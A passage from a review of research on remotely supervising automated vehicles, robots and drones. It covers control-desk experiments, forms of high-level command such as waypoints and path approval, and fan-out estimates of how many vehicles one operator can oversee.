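| Kettwich and colleagues | 12 control-centre professionals | One shuttle with a problem, on a fleet map | None |
| Schrank and colleagues | 34 people with engineering degrees | One shuttle | None |
| Wolf and colleagues | 36 people online | One car | Two versions, always in the same order |
| Price | 54 and 42 specialists and novices | One approach to a set of traffic lights | Standard tools, in varied order |
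| Xu and colleagues | 6 drone pilots | 5, 10 and 15 drones | None |

#### The German desk

The professionals who saw the mock-up in 2021 clicked through three problems by video conference: a steering fault, an obstacle that the shuttle could not identify, and a suitcase in the door. They rated the mock-up as easy to use but rated their own situation awareness near the middle of the scale. When asked what was missing, three wanted the system to rank problems by priority, and all three gave this the highest possible importance. Three wanted new messages to stand out visually, two wanted a sound, and four wanted to know how many passengers were on board.

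The working desk has seven screens. Three show video, three show the vehicle's technical details, the list of requests and a map, and the last is a touchscreen for replying. Schrank and colleagues recruited people aged 23 to 31 with the engineering qualifications that German law requires of a Technical Supervisor. Their three tasks were to clear a shuttle to continue after it had mistaken reflections in a puddle for an obstacle, mark a path round a parked vehicle, and choose a detour round a closed road.

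Participants did each task by itself and then while listening to a series of digits, one every five seconds. In the easier version of this second task, they had to say whether each digit matched the one before it. In the harder version, they compared it with the digit two places back, which takes more working memory.

| Average result | No second task | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
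| Time to clear the shuttle past the puddle | 33 seconds | 29 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Time to mark a path | 51 seconds | 47 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Time to choose a detour | 46 seconds | 45 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Self-rated situation awareness (−5 to 13) | 7.6 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Workload (1 to 21) | 6.6 | 8.7 | 10.3 |

Participants accepted new requests in about six to eight seconds on average, and the second task with digits did not reliably change this. The harder version of that task made them feel busier and less aware of the situation. They were also slower with it than with the easier version, but not reliably slower than with no second task.

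That last result probably makes the desk look better than it is. Everyone did the tasks without digits first, so they had more practice by the time the digits were added. That practice may explain why they were fastest with the easier version, and it could have hidden part of the delay that the second task caused.

Schrank and colleagues conclude that the desk keeps workload manageable in routine cases, and advise against giving assistants extra duties such as passenger information. They also point out that the digits competed only mildly for participants' attention, because participants heard them and could keep their eyes on the screens. A second shuttle would compete for the same screens and require its own decisions. The researchers measured speed, not how often people misread a scene, so the results show that trained people can use the desk for simple requests, but not that its seven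 screens are better than three or that it prevents mistakes.

#### The Munich comparison

After interviewing experts, Wolf and colleagues built two versions of a single-screen display. One always showed the same 29 items. The other showed fewer while the car drove itself and added the rest when the car needed help. In an online simulation made from photographs, 36 people used each version to guide a car along a street by clicking on the road.

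Participants took an average of 77 seconds with the fixed display and 65 with the changing one. They also rated the changing display easier to use, at 76.6 out of 100 compared with 68.5. But everyone used the fixed display first and repeated the same scene with the changing one, so they already knew what to do the second time. A third of them saw no difference between the two. The improvement may therefore come more from practice than from the display.

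The participants also rated the items, and placed much less value than the experts on outside sound and the camera inside the car, neither of which their task required. Asking users what they need after a simple exercise can mislead, because an item that seems like clutter on an ordinary day may be essential when a passenger is ill or a siren is approaching. A display that hides such items should bring them back as soon as they become relevant.

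#### Many drones at once

Xu and colleagues gave their six pilots seven-minute simulated missions in which the drones inspected five buildings by themselves and the pilots stepped in when something went wrong. The researchers measured situation awareness with Endsley's method, freezing each mission three times to ask questions. A score of 1 meant every answer was right.

The average score on questions about individual drones, such as how many had stopped and why, fell from 0.86 with 5 drones to 0.63 with 10 and 0.61 with 15. The average score on questions about the mission's progress fell much less, from 0.76 to 0.71 and 0.70. As the number of drones grew, the pilots therefore seem to have lost track of details but kept the overview, as one might hope with a display that puts the overview first.

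The scores for the separate mission questions are less encouraging. Pilots got better at saying which buildings had drones at work, from 0.65 to 0.80, but with 15 drones and five buildings, a pilot who guessed "all of them" would probably be right. They got worse at saying how many buildings had finished sides, from 0.85 to 0.58, and averaging the questions hid this decline. The larger fleets also had more satellite positioning faults, so pilots had to handle more problems as well as more drones.

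Pilots' workload rose from 4.2 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale as the fleet grew. They had time to improve the routes when they had 5 drones, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone and reacted to alerts, and one described repeatedly going through a mental checklist. Showing several levels of detail did not remove the need to switch attention. The experiment had six pilots and no other display for comparison, so it cannot show whether they would have managed worse with a flat map and a row of camera pictures.

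Two of the pilots asked for the drones to be grouped, for example by building, so that they could monitor and command each group as a unit. The prototype had no such groups, so the experiment did not test whether a pilot would notice a single drone in trouble in a group.

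## Giving vehicles instructions instead of steering them

A better display helps an operator understand a scene, but the operator still has to tell the vehicle what to do. Steering a robotaxi past traffic cones requires the operator to judge every gap, while approving the car's own plan may take only one click. Supporters of higher-level commands expect them to reduce cognitive load and free operators sooner for other vehicles.

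### From steering to approving

With *direct steering*, the most basic form of remote driving, the operator has to see the lane, the cones and everyone nearby, choose a path and speed, and keep correcting both. Driving through 100 metres of roadworks at 10 kilometres per hour takes 36 seconds, and the operator cannot safely look away during that time.

Poor connections make steering a vehicle remotely harder. In *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), 25 people steered a simulated car past hazards such as pedestrians and a rolling obstacle. In the impaired conditions, the total delay was roughly 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, during which a car at 30 kilometres per hour travels 4 to 6 metres. Longer delays and poorer video each increased the drivers' load but affected their driving only modestly.

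*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a variant called *shared control*, in which software on the vehicle overrides any steering that would cause a collision. This makes mistakes less dangerous, but the operator still has to steer the whole way.

An operator can instead draw a path, which researchers call *trajectory guidance*. The vehicle steers itself along the path, so delay matters less, but the operator still has to see every obstacle and plan around it. In an early version that Majstorović and colleagues describe, the operator supplied a few metres of path at a time, and the vehicle stopped at the end of each piece unless the next had arrived. The operator therefore had to attend to the vehicle almost as closely as when steering it, and *Trajectory Guidance* (2024) calls the constant need for new pieces a significant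 drawback.

In *waypoint guidance*, the operator clicks a few points on a map or camera image. The vehicle fits a path through them and adjusts it to what its sensors detect. The operator decides where the vehicle should go, but not exactly how it gets there, and has to check that the path is acceptable. They can look away while the vehicle drives from point to point, but may have to set new points if something blocks it.

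Choosing a manoeuvre requires even less input. The operator presses a button such as "bypass from left" or "wait", and the vehicle works out the path and speed. The operator has to see whether the left side is clear and whether the manoeuvre makes sense, then check that the vehicle does what they expect.

Finally, the vehicle can propose a plan for the operator to approve. In the systems Majstorović and colleagues describe, software calculates many possible paths, groups similar ones and offers the best of each group. Researchers call this *interactive path planning*. The operator only has to choose a path or reject them all, but needs to understand the scene well enough to recognise a bad proposal.

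The time a request takes up can be divided into three parts:

*t* = *u* + *c* + *m*,

where *u* is the time to understand the scene, *c* the time to give the command and *m* the time spent monitoring the result. Higher-level commands mainly shorten *c*. Suppose that understanding takes 15 seconds and monitoring takes 20. If a simpler command cuts *c* from 20 seconds to 5, the total falls from 55 seconds to 40. The operator gives the command four times as fast but saves only about a quarter of the time. The saving is larger if the operator can leave the vehicle to finish unwatched.

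### Three ways through the same roadworks

*Introducing ROADS* compares path planning, waypoint guidance and trajectory guidance. The 23 participants were aged 18 to 28 and had no experience of remote control. One to four simulated vehicles approached motorway roadworks and requested help at the same moment, and participants had 120 seconds to get them through. Each vehicle had to cover 600 metres and started with a path for the first 200.

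Participants saw the road from above on a single monitor. They could open two vehicles at a time, one to guide and one only to watch, while any others waited in a list. The vehicles controlled their own speed and avoided collisions, but followed any path they received without checking that it led out of the roadworks. Each participant tried every method with one, two, three and four requests, in varied order, for a total of 30 requests.

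| | Path planning | Waypoint guidance | Trajectory guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What participants did | Chose a path the vehicle proposed | Clicked points on the road | Drew a path with the mouse |
| Fewest inputs per vehicle, without zooming out | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 20-point scale) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 82.5 | 65.2 | 58.5 |
| Deviation from lane centre, adjusted for distance covered (lower is better) | 96 | 132 | 130 |
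| Preference | First | Second | Third |

Participants missed more requests as the number of vehicles rose, and the increase was steepest when they had to draw paths. *Neglect time*, the average time that a stopped vehicle needed help but nobody was working on it, also rose with the number of requests. It was always shortest with path planning and longest with trajectory guidance.

The form of the command affected workload almost as much as the number of vehicles. Average workload rose by 4.0 points, from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four. Replacing trajectory guidance with path planning reduced it by 3.7 points.

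Extra vehicles had less effect on the quality of the paths. Adjusted for distance, deviation from the lane centre was only about a quarter higher with four requests than with one, so overload mainly meant that vehicles were left waiting. The eye-tracking results are consistent with this. With two or more requests, participants spent slightly over 60% of their looking time on the vehicle they were guiding, around 30% on the one they could only watch, and only a few per cent on the list of waiting vehicles.

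The researchers suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be suitable, and two ideal because satisfaction peaked at two. But lower scores meant greater satisfaction on their scale, and participants gave one request a better score than two, so the experiment provides no good evidence that people prefer two.

Path planning also benefited because at least one of the proposed paths was always suitable, which would not always be true on a real street. The result applies best to a vehicle that can find a way through but lacks permission or confidence to take it. The researchers recommend keeping waypoints as a backup for other cases. They also left out transmission delay and tested only one kind of roadworks. The participants were alert young people who played video games for an average of 13 hours a week.

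### Pens, mice and steering wheels

*Interaction Methods for Teleoperation* describes a study at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in which Nick, Käppler and Deml showed 18 people aged 19 to 35 videos of six real traffic situations, filmed on a rainy day. Participants used a touch pen on a simplified view from above to draw a path, tap waypoints, or label the obstacle as free space, a static object or a moving object.

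In labelling, which researchers call *perception modification*, the operator gives the vehicle a fact but no route, unlike in the other commands. The vehicle then plans the whole manoeuvre itself.

| | Labelling the obstacle | Drawing a path | Placing waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per request | 28 seconds | 34 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 1 to 21) | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.2 |

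The differences in time were not statistically significant. Workload was significantly lower with labelling than with either other method, although according to the paper's abstract, workload did not differ between methods.

Choosing one of three labels takes only a moment, so participants probably spent most of the 28 seconds understanding the scene. If so, simplifying the command further would save little time. Participants also became faster with every method through practice, as they saw the same six situations three times.

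Participants in Karlsruhe liked waypoints least and found them less usable than drawing, whereas ROADS participants ranked waypoints above drawing. Differences in equipment and task may explain this. Drawing a short line with a pen is easy, but ROADS participants had to drag a mouse repeatedly to guide vehicles through hundreds of metres of roadworks. Some people in Karlsruhe also found it unclear how to use waypoints, perhaps because they had no guidance on how many to place or how far apart. A company therefore can't choose a command by its ranking alone.

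*Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer, 2024) compared input devices on a one-tenth-scale model car. Seven experts in remote operation drove it around a course about 30 metres long, marked with foam cubes. With a steering wheel, they controlled direction and speed together. With a mouse and keyboard or a touchscreen, they first placed waypoints and then controlled the speed as the car followed them.

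The median time was 80 seconds with the wheel, 101 with the mouse and 111 with the touchscreen. At the model's top speed, 30 metres takes about 86 seconds, so people using the wheel must have driven at nearly that speed and cut corners. People using the mouse or touchscreen probably spent most of the extra time placing points.

The experts nevertheless preferred the mouse and liked the wheel least. Their median workload was 34 out of 100 with the mouse and 53 with the wheel. Wolf and colleagues call this difference significant, but their p-value is 0.20, well above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The study also had only seven participants, so the finding is suggestive at best.

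In this experiment, waypoints seemed to make the task less demanding but also made it longer, although supporters of higher-level commands often expect them to reduce both effort and time. Because the experts still had to control the speed, they could not have left the car to help another. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) describes a similar trade-off in earlier research, where trajectory guidance was slower than steering but worked better with delay and on slippery roads.

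No one crashed the model car with any device, but the course was wide and had no moving obstacles. One expert felt better able to react to unexpected events with the wheel, though the course offered no chance to test this.

### When the menu lacks the right command

To offer a menu of manoeuvres, designers must predict what operators will want to do. In *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tener and Lanir (2024) asked 17 people with remote operation experience which commands they would use in ten situations, from a fallen tree to a sick passenger. They wanted a set of commands that would resolve most situations without manual driving, but the most frequent suggestion was "take manual control", with 72 mentions, followed by "continue" (51) and "reroute" (45).

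The researchers then showed seven of the participants draft menus for three situations. Five were reluctant to use "continue" when a tree blocked the road, and most thought it too risky for joining heavy traffic. Five said they would rather steer in heavy traffic. One of them wanted the vehicle to respond at once and wanted to be able to change the action, for instance if a motorcycle entered the junction.

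*Guiding, not Driving* presents a tablet interface for these commands. The interface shows the vehicle and the surrounding road, with a menu of commands that suit the detected problem. A second tab lists every available command, in case the software has misjudged the situation. The tablet sits beside a steering wheel and pedals, so operators can still drive when no command is suitable.

In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) tested a version made of 175 linked screens with 14 experts, 12 of whom had extensive experience operating ground vehicles remotely. Each expert clicked through three situations: police vehicles blocking a road, a junction with heavy traffic, and an obstacle in the lane. Sessions averaged 90 minutes.

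All but one of the experts thought that guiding vehicles by command was realistic and desirable, but four of these said it depended on the situation. One estimated that commands would work in seven cases out of ten. The experts gave the interface an average usability score of 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), almost the same as the average of 21 other studies. On scales from −2 to 2, they rated it 0.9 for usefulness and 1.1 for satisfaction.

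These are good scores for an early design, but they don't show that commands reduce load. The experts clicked through prepared pictures of traffic that did not respond freely, and the researchers measured neither workload nor completion time. Tener and Lanir are unsure whether commands save time, because the operator has to monitor the vehicle until it resolves the situation.

The estimate of seven cases in ten helps show when a menu is worthwhile. Suppose that a suitable menu command takes 20 seconds and drawing a path takes 40. If the menu has nothing suitable, the operator spends 15 seconds finding this out and then draws a path, taking 55 seconds in total. Trying the menu first would take an average of

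0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 55 = 30.5 seconds.

That is still faster than drawing every time. But if the menu were suitable in fewer than about 43% of cases, trying it first would be slower on average. The calculation also assumes that operators recognise when nothing on the menu is suitable. An operator in a hurry might choose the closest match, which could be wrong.

Even the right command can be unclear. The tablet's "progress slowly" button was meant for situations such as edging into a busy junction, but one expert asked whether the vehicle would roll forward and then stop, or move a fixed distance. Experts suggested several solutions, including having the vehicle move only while the operator holds the button down.

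How much attention a single-button command takes depends on how the vehicle responds. If the vehicle always moves half a metre and stops, the operator can check the result afterwards. If it keeps moving until someone stops it, the operator has to watch continuously, which can take as much attention as steering.

### Previews, confirmation and undoing

A *preview* shows what a command will make the vehicle do. In the model-car experiment, the display joined the waypoints with a line and marked the car's width on either side. The line turned red where a bend was too tight. Participants could move the points, delete the last one, or display the path the car would actually take.

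Participants liked these functions, though not all of them used the simulated path. The simulated path was useful because the car tended to cut the corners of the line they had drawn. An operator guiding a robotaxi around cones would also need to see it, since the drawn line might clear a cone that the car's rear wheel would hit.

The tablet interface projected a path in front of the vehicle, and this path grew longer as the vehicle went faster. It also showed a transparent red wall when the vehicle had stopped, but 11 of the 14 experts did not understand what the wall meant. Designers need to test whether operators interpret a preview correctly, because a misunderstood preview gives them more to work out.

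A preview can also become outdated while the operator looks at it. One of Tener and Lanir's experts objected that plotting a route creates "something static in a dynamic world". Letting operators attach conditions to a path partly solves this problem. According to Wolf and colleagues, operators could use Cruise's interface to tell a vehicle to wait until nearby objects had cleared or a traffic light had turned green. The operator then did not have to choose the exact moment to move.

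Confirmation lets the operator catch a mistake before the vehicle acts on it. On the tablet, selecting "reroute" brings up buttons to find another route, confirm or cancel. Some experts complained of too many confirmations. Each one takes time, and operators who see them constantly may start to click without checking. It seems reasonable to require confirmation for commands that are hard to reverse, such as driving onto a pavement, but to let "wait" take effect immediately.

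Confirmation cannot determine which commands a vehicle should refuse. Tener and Lanir propose letting operators override a rule, such as a ban on crossing a solid line, but not a physical obstacle, such as a wall. Perception modification complicates this distinction because an operator who wrongly labels a solid object as free space removes the detection that would have stopped the vehicle. It may therefore need the most careful safeguards, such as a check against a second sensor, even though it had the lowest workload in the Karlsruhe experiment.

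Before the vehicle moves, the operator can undo a command by deleting the path, but afterwards they may have to stop the vehicle, find out where it is and plan a way back. The ROADS software had no quick way to delete a path and stop the vehicle, which the researchers call a notable omission. Vehicles could reverse, but one participant had evidently not noticed this and suggested adding it. Operators under pressure are even less likely to find a hidden command, so the controls for stopping and reversing should always be visible. Experts in both of Tener and Lanir's studies also wanted a physical emergency stop button, separate from the screen.

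### Returning to an unfinished command

An operator who leaves one vehicle to help another may return to a half-drawn path, a command the vehicle has not started, or a manoeuvre already under way. People resume interrupted tasks slowly and may confuse one with another, so the display should show how far each command has progressed. It should also show who is in control. The tablet labels the controller as the vehicle, a remote assistant or a remote driver, but several experts wanted the label to be more prominent.

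Tener and Lanir designed other cues for operators who join a case without knowing its history. A bar at the top shows road signs the vehicle has passed and any trouble ahead, and a red circle can mark the reason it stopped. One expert found the signs especially useful because operators arrive with no context. Others asked for recordings from before and after an incident, and one wanted a clock showing how long the passenger had been waiting.

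The same cues could help operators returning to a case, but ROADS did not test this. It required participants to move between vehicles but did not measure how long they took to resume each one. A direct test would interrupt operators halfway through a command, change something in the scene, and record how long they take to resume and any mistakes they make.

Designers also have to decide when the display should switch an operator between vehicles. One ROADS participant wanted the main view to switch automatically to the most urgent case after a short visual warning. This could help an operator who was only monitoring a manoeuvre, but would interrupt one who was drawing a path. A safer design might show the warning immediately and let the operator finish or save the path before switching.

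An unsent path can become dangerous if the street changes. Suppose an operator places two waypoints beyond some traffic cones, then helps another vehicle for 40 seconds, during which a van parks on the second waypoint. The display should keep the waypoints as a draft, check them against the vehicle's latest sensor data and mark the blocked one. It should also require the operator to look at the current picture before sending the path.

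A manoeuvre command contains less detail that can become outdated. Telling a vehicle to "bypass from left" around a stopped van leaves the vehicle to find the gap that exists when it moves, and the operator has only one decision to remember. The operator still has to check that passing on the left makes sense, because the van's driver may now be unloading there.

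## How many vehicles one person can handle

Simpler commands free an operator sooner, which should let one person cover more vehicles. After two decades of research, estimates of how many one person can handle range from 2 to 12 automated vehicles or robots, according to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, and some companies report more than 20. The figures differ mainly because they are for different jobs.

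Most of the earlier experiments combined watching vehicles with helping them, so their results depend on how long the help takes and how often the vehicles need it. Participants who spend two minutes on each intervention will handle fewer vehicles than participants who spend ten seconds, even if both groups are equally good at watching. A vehicle that needs help every five minutes generates twelve times as much work as one that needs it once an hour.

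Researchers also disagree about what counts as handling a vehicle. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* describes two ways to measure how many search robots a person can direct. Researchers can add robots until the team's total output stops rising, or give people more robots than they could use and count how many are active on average. Neither method treats an idle robot as a failure. That is reasonable for robots searching a building, but a robotaxi waiting for help may be blocking a junction. A regulator who treated long waits or missed problems as failures would conclude that the same people can handle fewer vehicles.

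### Neglect time and interaction time

*Fan-out* is an estimate of how many vehicles one person can serve. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two durations. *Neglect time* (*NT*) is how long a vehicle keeps working acceptably after the operator turns to something else. (The ROADS experiment used the term differently, for the time a stopped vehicle waits for attention.) *Interaction time* (*IT*) is how long the operator then needs to get the vehicle working acceptably again.

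Each vehicle goes through a cycle that lasts *NT* + *IT* and occupies the operator for *IT* of that time. It therefore takes up a share *IT*/(*NT* + *IT*) of the operator's attention. Dividing 1 by that share gives the number of vehicles that would fill the operator's time completely:

*FO* = (*NT* + *IT*)/*IT* = *NT*/*IT* + 1.

While one vehicle drives unattended, the operator has time to serve *NT*/*IT* others. If a robotaxi drives for 600 seconds between problems and each problem takes 45 seconds to solve, fan-out is 600/45 + 1 = 14.3, or about 14 vehicles. If the operator steers the vehicle directly, neglect time is close to zero and fan-out is close to 1.

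No real operator would reach the maximum of fourteen vehicles, because the vehicles would have to need help one at a time and the operator would be busy 98% of the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. The operator in this example reaches 70% with ten vehicles. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also found evidence, from a computer simulation of several operators sharing the work, that people may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

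#### Why people leave vehicles alone for less time

Neglect time appears to depend on the operator as well as the vehicle, so tests without an operator can overestimate it. In simulation, Olsen and Wood placed a robot at random, gave it a random goal and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than the periods for which people left the robots alone.

Videotapes of the sessions showed why. People redirected a robot before it reached a dead end if they could see it heading there. They also gave robots short, easy goals because they did not trust the robots to solve small problems. Olsen and Wood therefore replaced neglect time with *activity time*, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Fan-out is then activity time divided by interaction time. This version fitted their data better, but it measures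 a robot and its user together, so the result can vary with the user.

The model in *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage by itself from how long a person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle. Actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the person's estimate becomes less accurate. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated the number.

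If the operator in the example expects trouble after 200 seconds and intervenes then, for 45 seconds each time, fan-out drops from 14 to about 5 (200/45 + 1), even though the vehicles are the same. An operator who trusts the vehicles too much leaves them alone for longer than the vehicles can manage.

#### Why interaction takes longer in a larger fleet

Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling that robot's goals and problems, working out a solution, and giving the command. They expect checking to take longer with more robots, and recalling to take longer as the robots' situations become more varied. In their experience, giving the command is a minor part of the total, which is another reason the simpler commands described in the previous section may save less time than their supporters hope.

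The basic formula ignores this growth. Suppose that every vehicle in the fleet adds 2 seconds of checking to each interaction. The interaction time for *n* vehicles becomes 45 + 2*n* seconds, and the largest fleet has to satisfy

*n* = 600/(45 + 2*n*) + 1.

The solution is about 10 vehicles, not 14. The 2 seconds are only an illustration, but with any such increase, fan-out measured with a few vehicles will be too high for a larger fleet.

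### Adding the time that vehicles wait

A vehicle that needs help may also have to wait before anyone starts to help it. Cummings and Mitchell distinguish two kinds of waiting. A vehicle may queue while the operator deals with another one, or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. They attribute this unnoticed waiting to a loss of situation awareness. Adding the total waiting time, *WT*, to the formula gives

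*FO* = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

If the robotaxis in the example wait 75 seconds on average, the operator's fan-out falls from a theoretical 14 vehicles to 600/(45 + 75) + 1 = 6.

Operators also need time to reorient themselves when they turn to a new vehicle. Cummings and Mitchell count this as part of interaction time, so the 45 seconds already include it, and adding it to the 75 would count it twice. They could not measure it separately because their software recorded when a participant selected a vehicle and when the participant sent a command, but not when the participant understood the situation.

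#### Four drones and twelve people

To find out how long vehicles wait in practice, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, supervise four simulated drones attacking air-defence targets. The drones flew themselves along planned routes. Participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened and answer questions from a simulated commander. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

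Participants took an average of 82 seconds to deal with a drone once they had selected it. Queueing averaged 35 seconds, and unnoticed waiting averaged 264 seconds. The researchers recorded unnoticed waiting only when a drone needed attention and the participant was doing nothing else, so the participants were not too busy to respond. Typically, they had forgotten to fire at a target and left a drone circling, or had let one fly into a danger zone.

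Counting the time drones spent waiting for the operator reduced the estimated number one person could handle by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The 36% drop came with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the participant objected within 30 seconds. That version should have removed most of the queueing, but participants still failed to notice drones that needed a new plan.

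The percentages are rough, because only three people used each version of the software and the waiting times varied widely. The finding that unnoticed waiting matters is probably more reliable, because it made up well over half of all delay in both the easy and the difficult sessions.

The formula also shows which improvements matter most. For the robotaxis in the example, it gives these results:

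| Change | Calculation | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600/(45 + 75) + 1 | 6.0 |
| Halve the interaction time | 600/(22.5 + 75) + 1 | 7.2 |
| Halve the waiting time | 600/(45 + 37.5) + 1 | 8.3 |
| Double the neglect time | 1,200/(45 + 75) + 1 | 11.0 |

With these numbers, better driving software helps most, and drawing the operator's attention to a stopped vehicle sooner helps more than letting the operator give commands faster.

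#### What the formula leaves out

Cummings and Mitchell intended their formula to set an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not to predict the exact number. Even as a limit, it is awkward because it counts the time a vehicle waits in a queue as time used by the operator, although the vehicle is waiting because the operator is busy with another one. With six robotaxis in the example, the operator spends only 270 of every 720 seconds (38%) helping them. Some of the remaining time goes on looking for trouble, but the operator might well manage a seventh vehicle if a slightly longer wait were acceptable.

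Waiting also depends on the size of the fleet. Vehicles in a fleet of twelve often need help at the same moment, which rarely happens with two, so a waiting time measured with four drones does not apply to a fleet of twelve. A company using the formula would have to measure the waits, calculate fan-out, and then measure the waits again with a fleet of about the size it calculated. It would also have to assume that vehicles get into trouble independently, which is wrong whenever one closed street stops several of them.

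### The Coventry experiment

Bogg and Birrell avoided some of these difficulties by testing only monitoring. Their 24 participants watched fleets of three, five, seven and nine vehicles for 15 minutes each, and monitored best with five to seven. With three, they needlessly passed vehicles to an imaginary colleague.

Each vehicle was a video of the view ahead, recorded in a simulation of the Coventry area. The vehicles stopped often, for about 20 seconds on average, and most stops were harmless waits at traffic lights, in congestion, for pedestrians or for passengers. Bogg and Birrell also included longer stops, averaging 51 seconds, to tempt people to intervene. In some, the vehicle sent a request for help. In others, it stayed still after the light had turned green, got boxed in at a junction, or stopped with no reason given. Besides the vehicle's message and the timer, a coloured border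 showed the vehicle's rating of how serious the situation was.

In Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), situation awareness was highest with five vehicles, and participants took 13 seconds on average to respond. Responding much faster would not necessarily have been better. The average stop ended by itself after 20 seconds, so a quicker operator would have handed over more vehicles that were about to move.

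The published accounts differ on how well one person can handle nine vehicles. According to the article's abstract, people can manage temporary surges of up to nine "without significant performance degradation", but according to the university's announcement, performance "dropped considerably" at nine. The two statements may refer to different measures. Until that is clear, nine is better treated as a load for a few busy minutes than as a normal assignment.

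#### Recorded vehicles

Videos let the researchers show every participant the same situations, which would be impossible with real traffic, but the participants' responses had no effect on what happened. Handing over a vehicle needlessly did not delay its passengers or take a colleague away from a real emergency, and missing a stuck vehicle did not cause a traffic jam. Real operators would see such consequences and might become more careful about intervening, or more anxious about failing to.

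Real operators would also have more information than the participants, who could not rewind the video, look behind the vehicle or speak to anyone inside it. The experiment tests how well people judge a stop from one camera and a short message, and a better-equipped operator might do it faster.

The university's claim that one person can "safely monitor" up to five vehicles goes further than the evidence, because the experiment measured attention and judgement in a setting where no accident could happen.

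#### New operators and short trials

The participants were experienced drivers with little experience of monitoring. Practice might raise the number of vehicles they could follow, since people who know a scene well are better at noticing what is out of place. It might also stop them from stepping in too early. But an operator who has watched the same vehicles behave well for six months may have stopped looking closely, and a study of newcomers cannot detect that effect.

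The Coventry trials lasted 15 minutes each, which is too short to reveal much about fatigue. The performance of Mackworth's radar watchers had clearly declined only after half an hour, and the Coventry participants had a new fleet size in each trial. The longest shifts that the robotaxi and truck companies reported to Senator Markey last 12 hours.

The short trials also make each person's score less reliable. Each vehicle produced a tempting stop about once every ten minutes, so a participant with three vehicles saw only four or five such stops, compared with 13 or 14 for a participant with nine. A single mistake changes the score much more with three vehicles than with nine. Averaging over 24 people reduces this problem but does not remove it.

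The frequency of these stops may matter more than the number of vehicles. Each extra vehicle brought its own stops, so participants with five to seven vehicles dealt with roughly 30 to 42 tempting situations an hour. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether they did best because of the number of vehicles they watched or because of how much they had to do. If the amount of activity matters, five vehicles that hardly ever stop could be as dull to monitor as Coventry's three, and a company with very reliable vehicles would need to assign more of them to each monitor to keep that person alert. A further experiment could test this by varying the number of stops while keeping the fleet the same size.

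### Ten trucks in the Scania simulator

A Swedish simulator study is sometimes cited for a higher number. In *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles*, Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues (2023) asked 15 employees of the truck maker Scania to look after ten automated trucks travelling between two freight hubs. Unlike the people in Coventry, they did every part of the job. They watched the trucks, kept them evenly spaced, approved manoeuvres, and sometimes moved to a second desk to drive.

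The researchers introduced five kinds of event. Roadworks delayed the trucks without setting off an alert. A bathtub lay in the road, and the operator had to let a truck cross the side line to get round it. A truck stopped at a puddle that its sensors could not interpret, and the operator drove the truck through. Another truck needed someone to drive it to its loading bay. In the last kind of event, a truck had a faulty sensor, and the operator had to order a safe stop.

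Several participants said they could monitor ten vehicles without difficulty as long as nothing else was happening, but they worried about having to deal with several problems at once. All participants had ten trucks throughout, so the study cannot show whether they would have done better with five or just as well with fifteen.

The participants' performance was less reassuring than their comments. Several missed alerts, even though each alert came with a sound and appeared in three places on the screen, disappearing from one of them after a few seconds. Participants asked for the most urgent alerts to be marked, and the researchers concluded from the missed alerts that operators should have to confirm each one. Some participants were also bored after only an hour and a half.

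The study also gives a reason not to add a large allowance for switching between tasks. The researchers had expected moving between watching, assisting and driving to be tiring or at least slow, but participants treated it as a natural part of the work and felt that the effort went into solving the problems. But this was only their impression, and laboratory studies have found switching delays too short for people to notice.

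Most participants developed automated or remotely operated trucks for a living, so they probably understood the system unusually well after the 15 minutes of introduction and practice. They may also have been more optimistic about it than outsiders would be. In addition, ten trucks on one familiar route are easier to follow than ten robotaxis scattered across a city. The study is therefore weak evidence that one person can safely handle ten vehicles, though it is good evidence about what such operators need from their screens.

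### More than twenty robots in Seoul

Evidence from working fleets avoids the artificial conditions of a simulator, but companies choose what to publish. Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean delivery service Baemin, released figures in December 2026 for the robots that carry groceries around Seoul's Gangnam district. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports that one operator could oversee two or three robots when the service started in February 2025 and can now oversee more than 20. The number had passed ten by April 2026, according to *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026).

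In the meantime, the robots improved, and operators now intervene about one-eighth as often per delivery as at the start. Operators also used to watch every robot continuously, whereas the system now gives them a specific task when a robot needs help. Woowa Brothers gives the new system much of the credit. But if an operator's capacity depended only on the number of interventions, cutting them to an eighth would have raised it from two or three robots to between 16 and 24. The figures therefore don't show how much the change in operators' work contributed.

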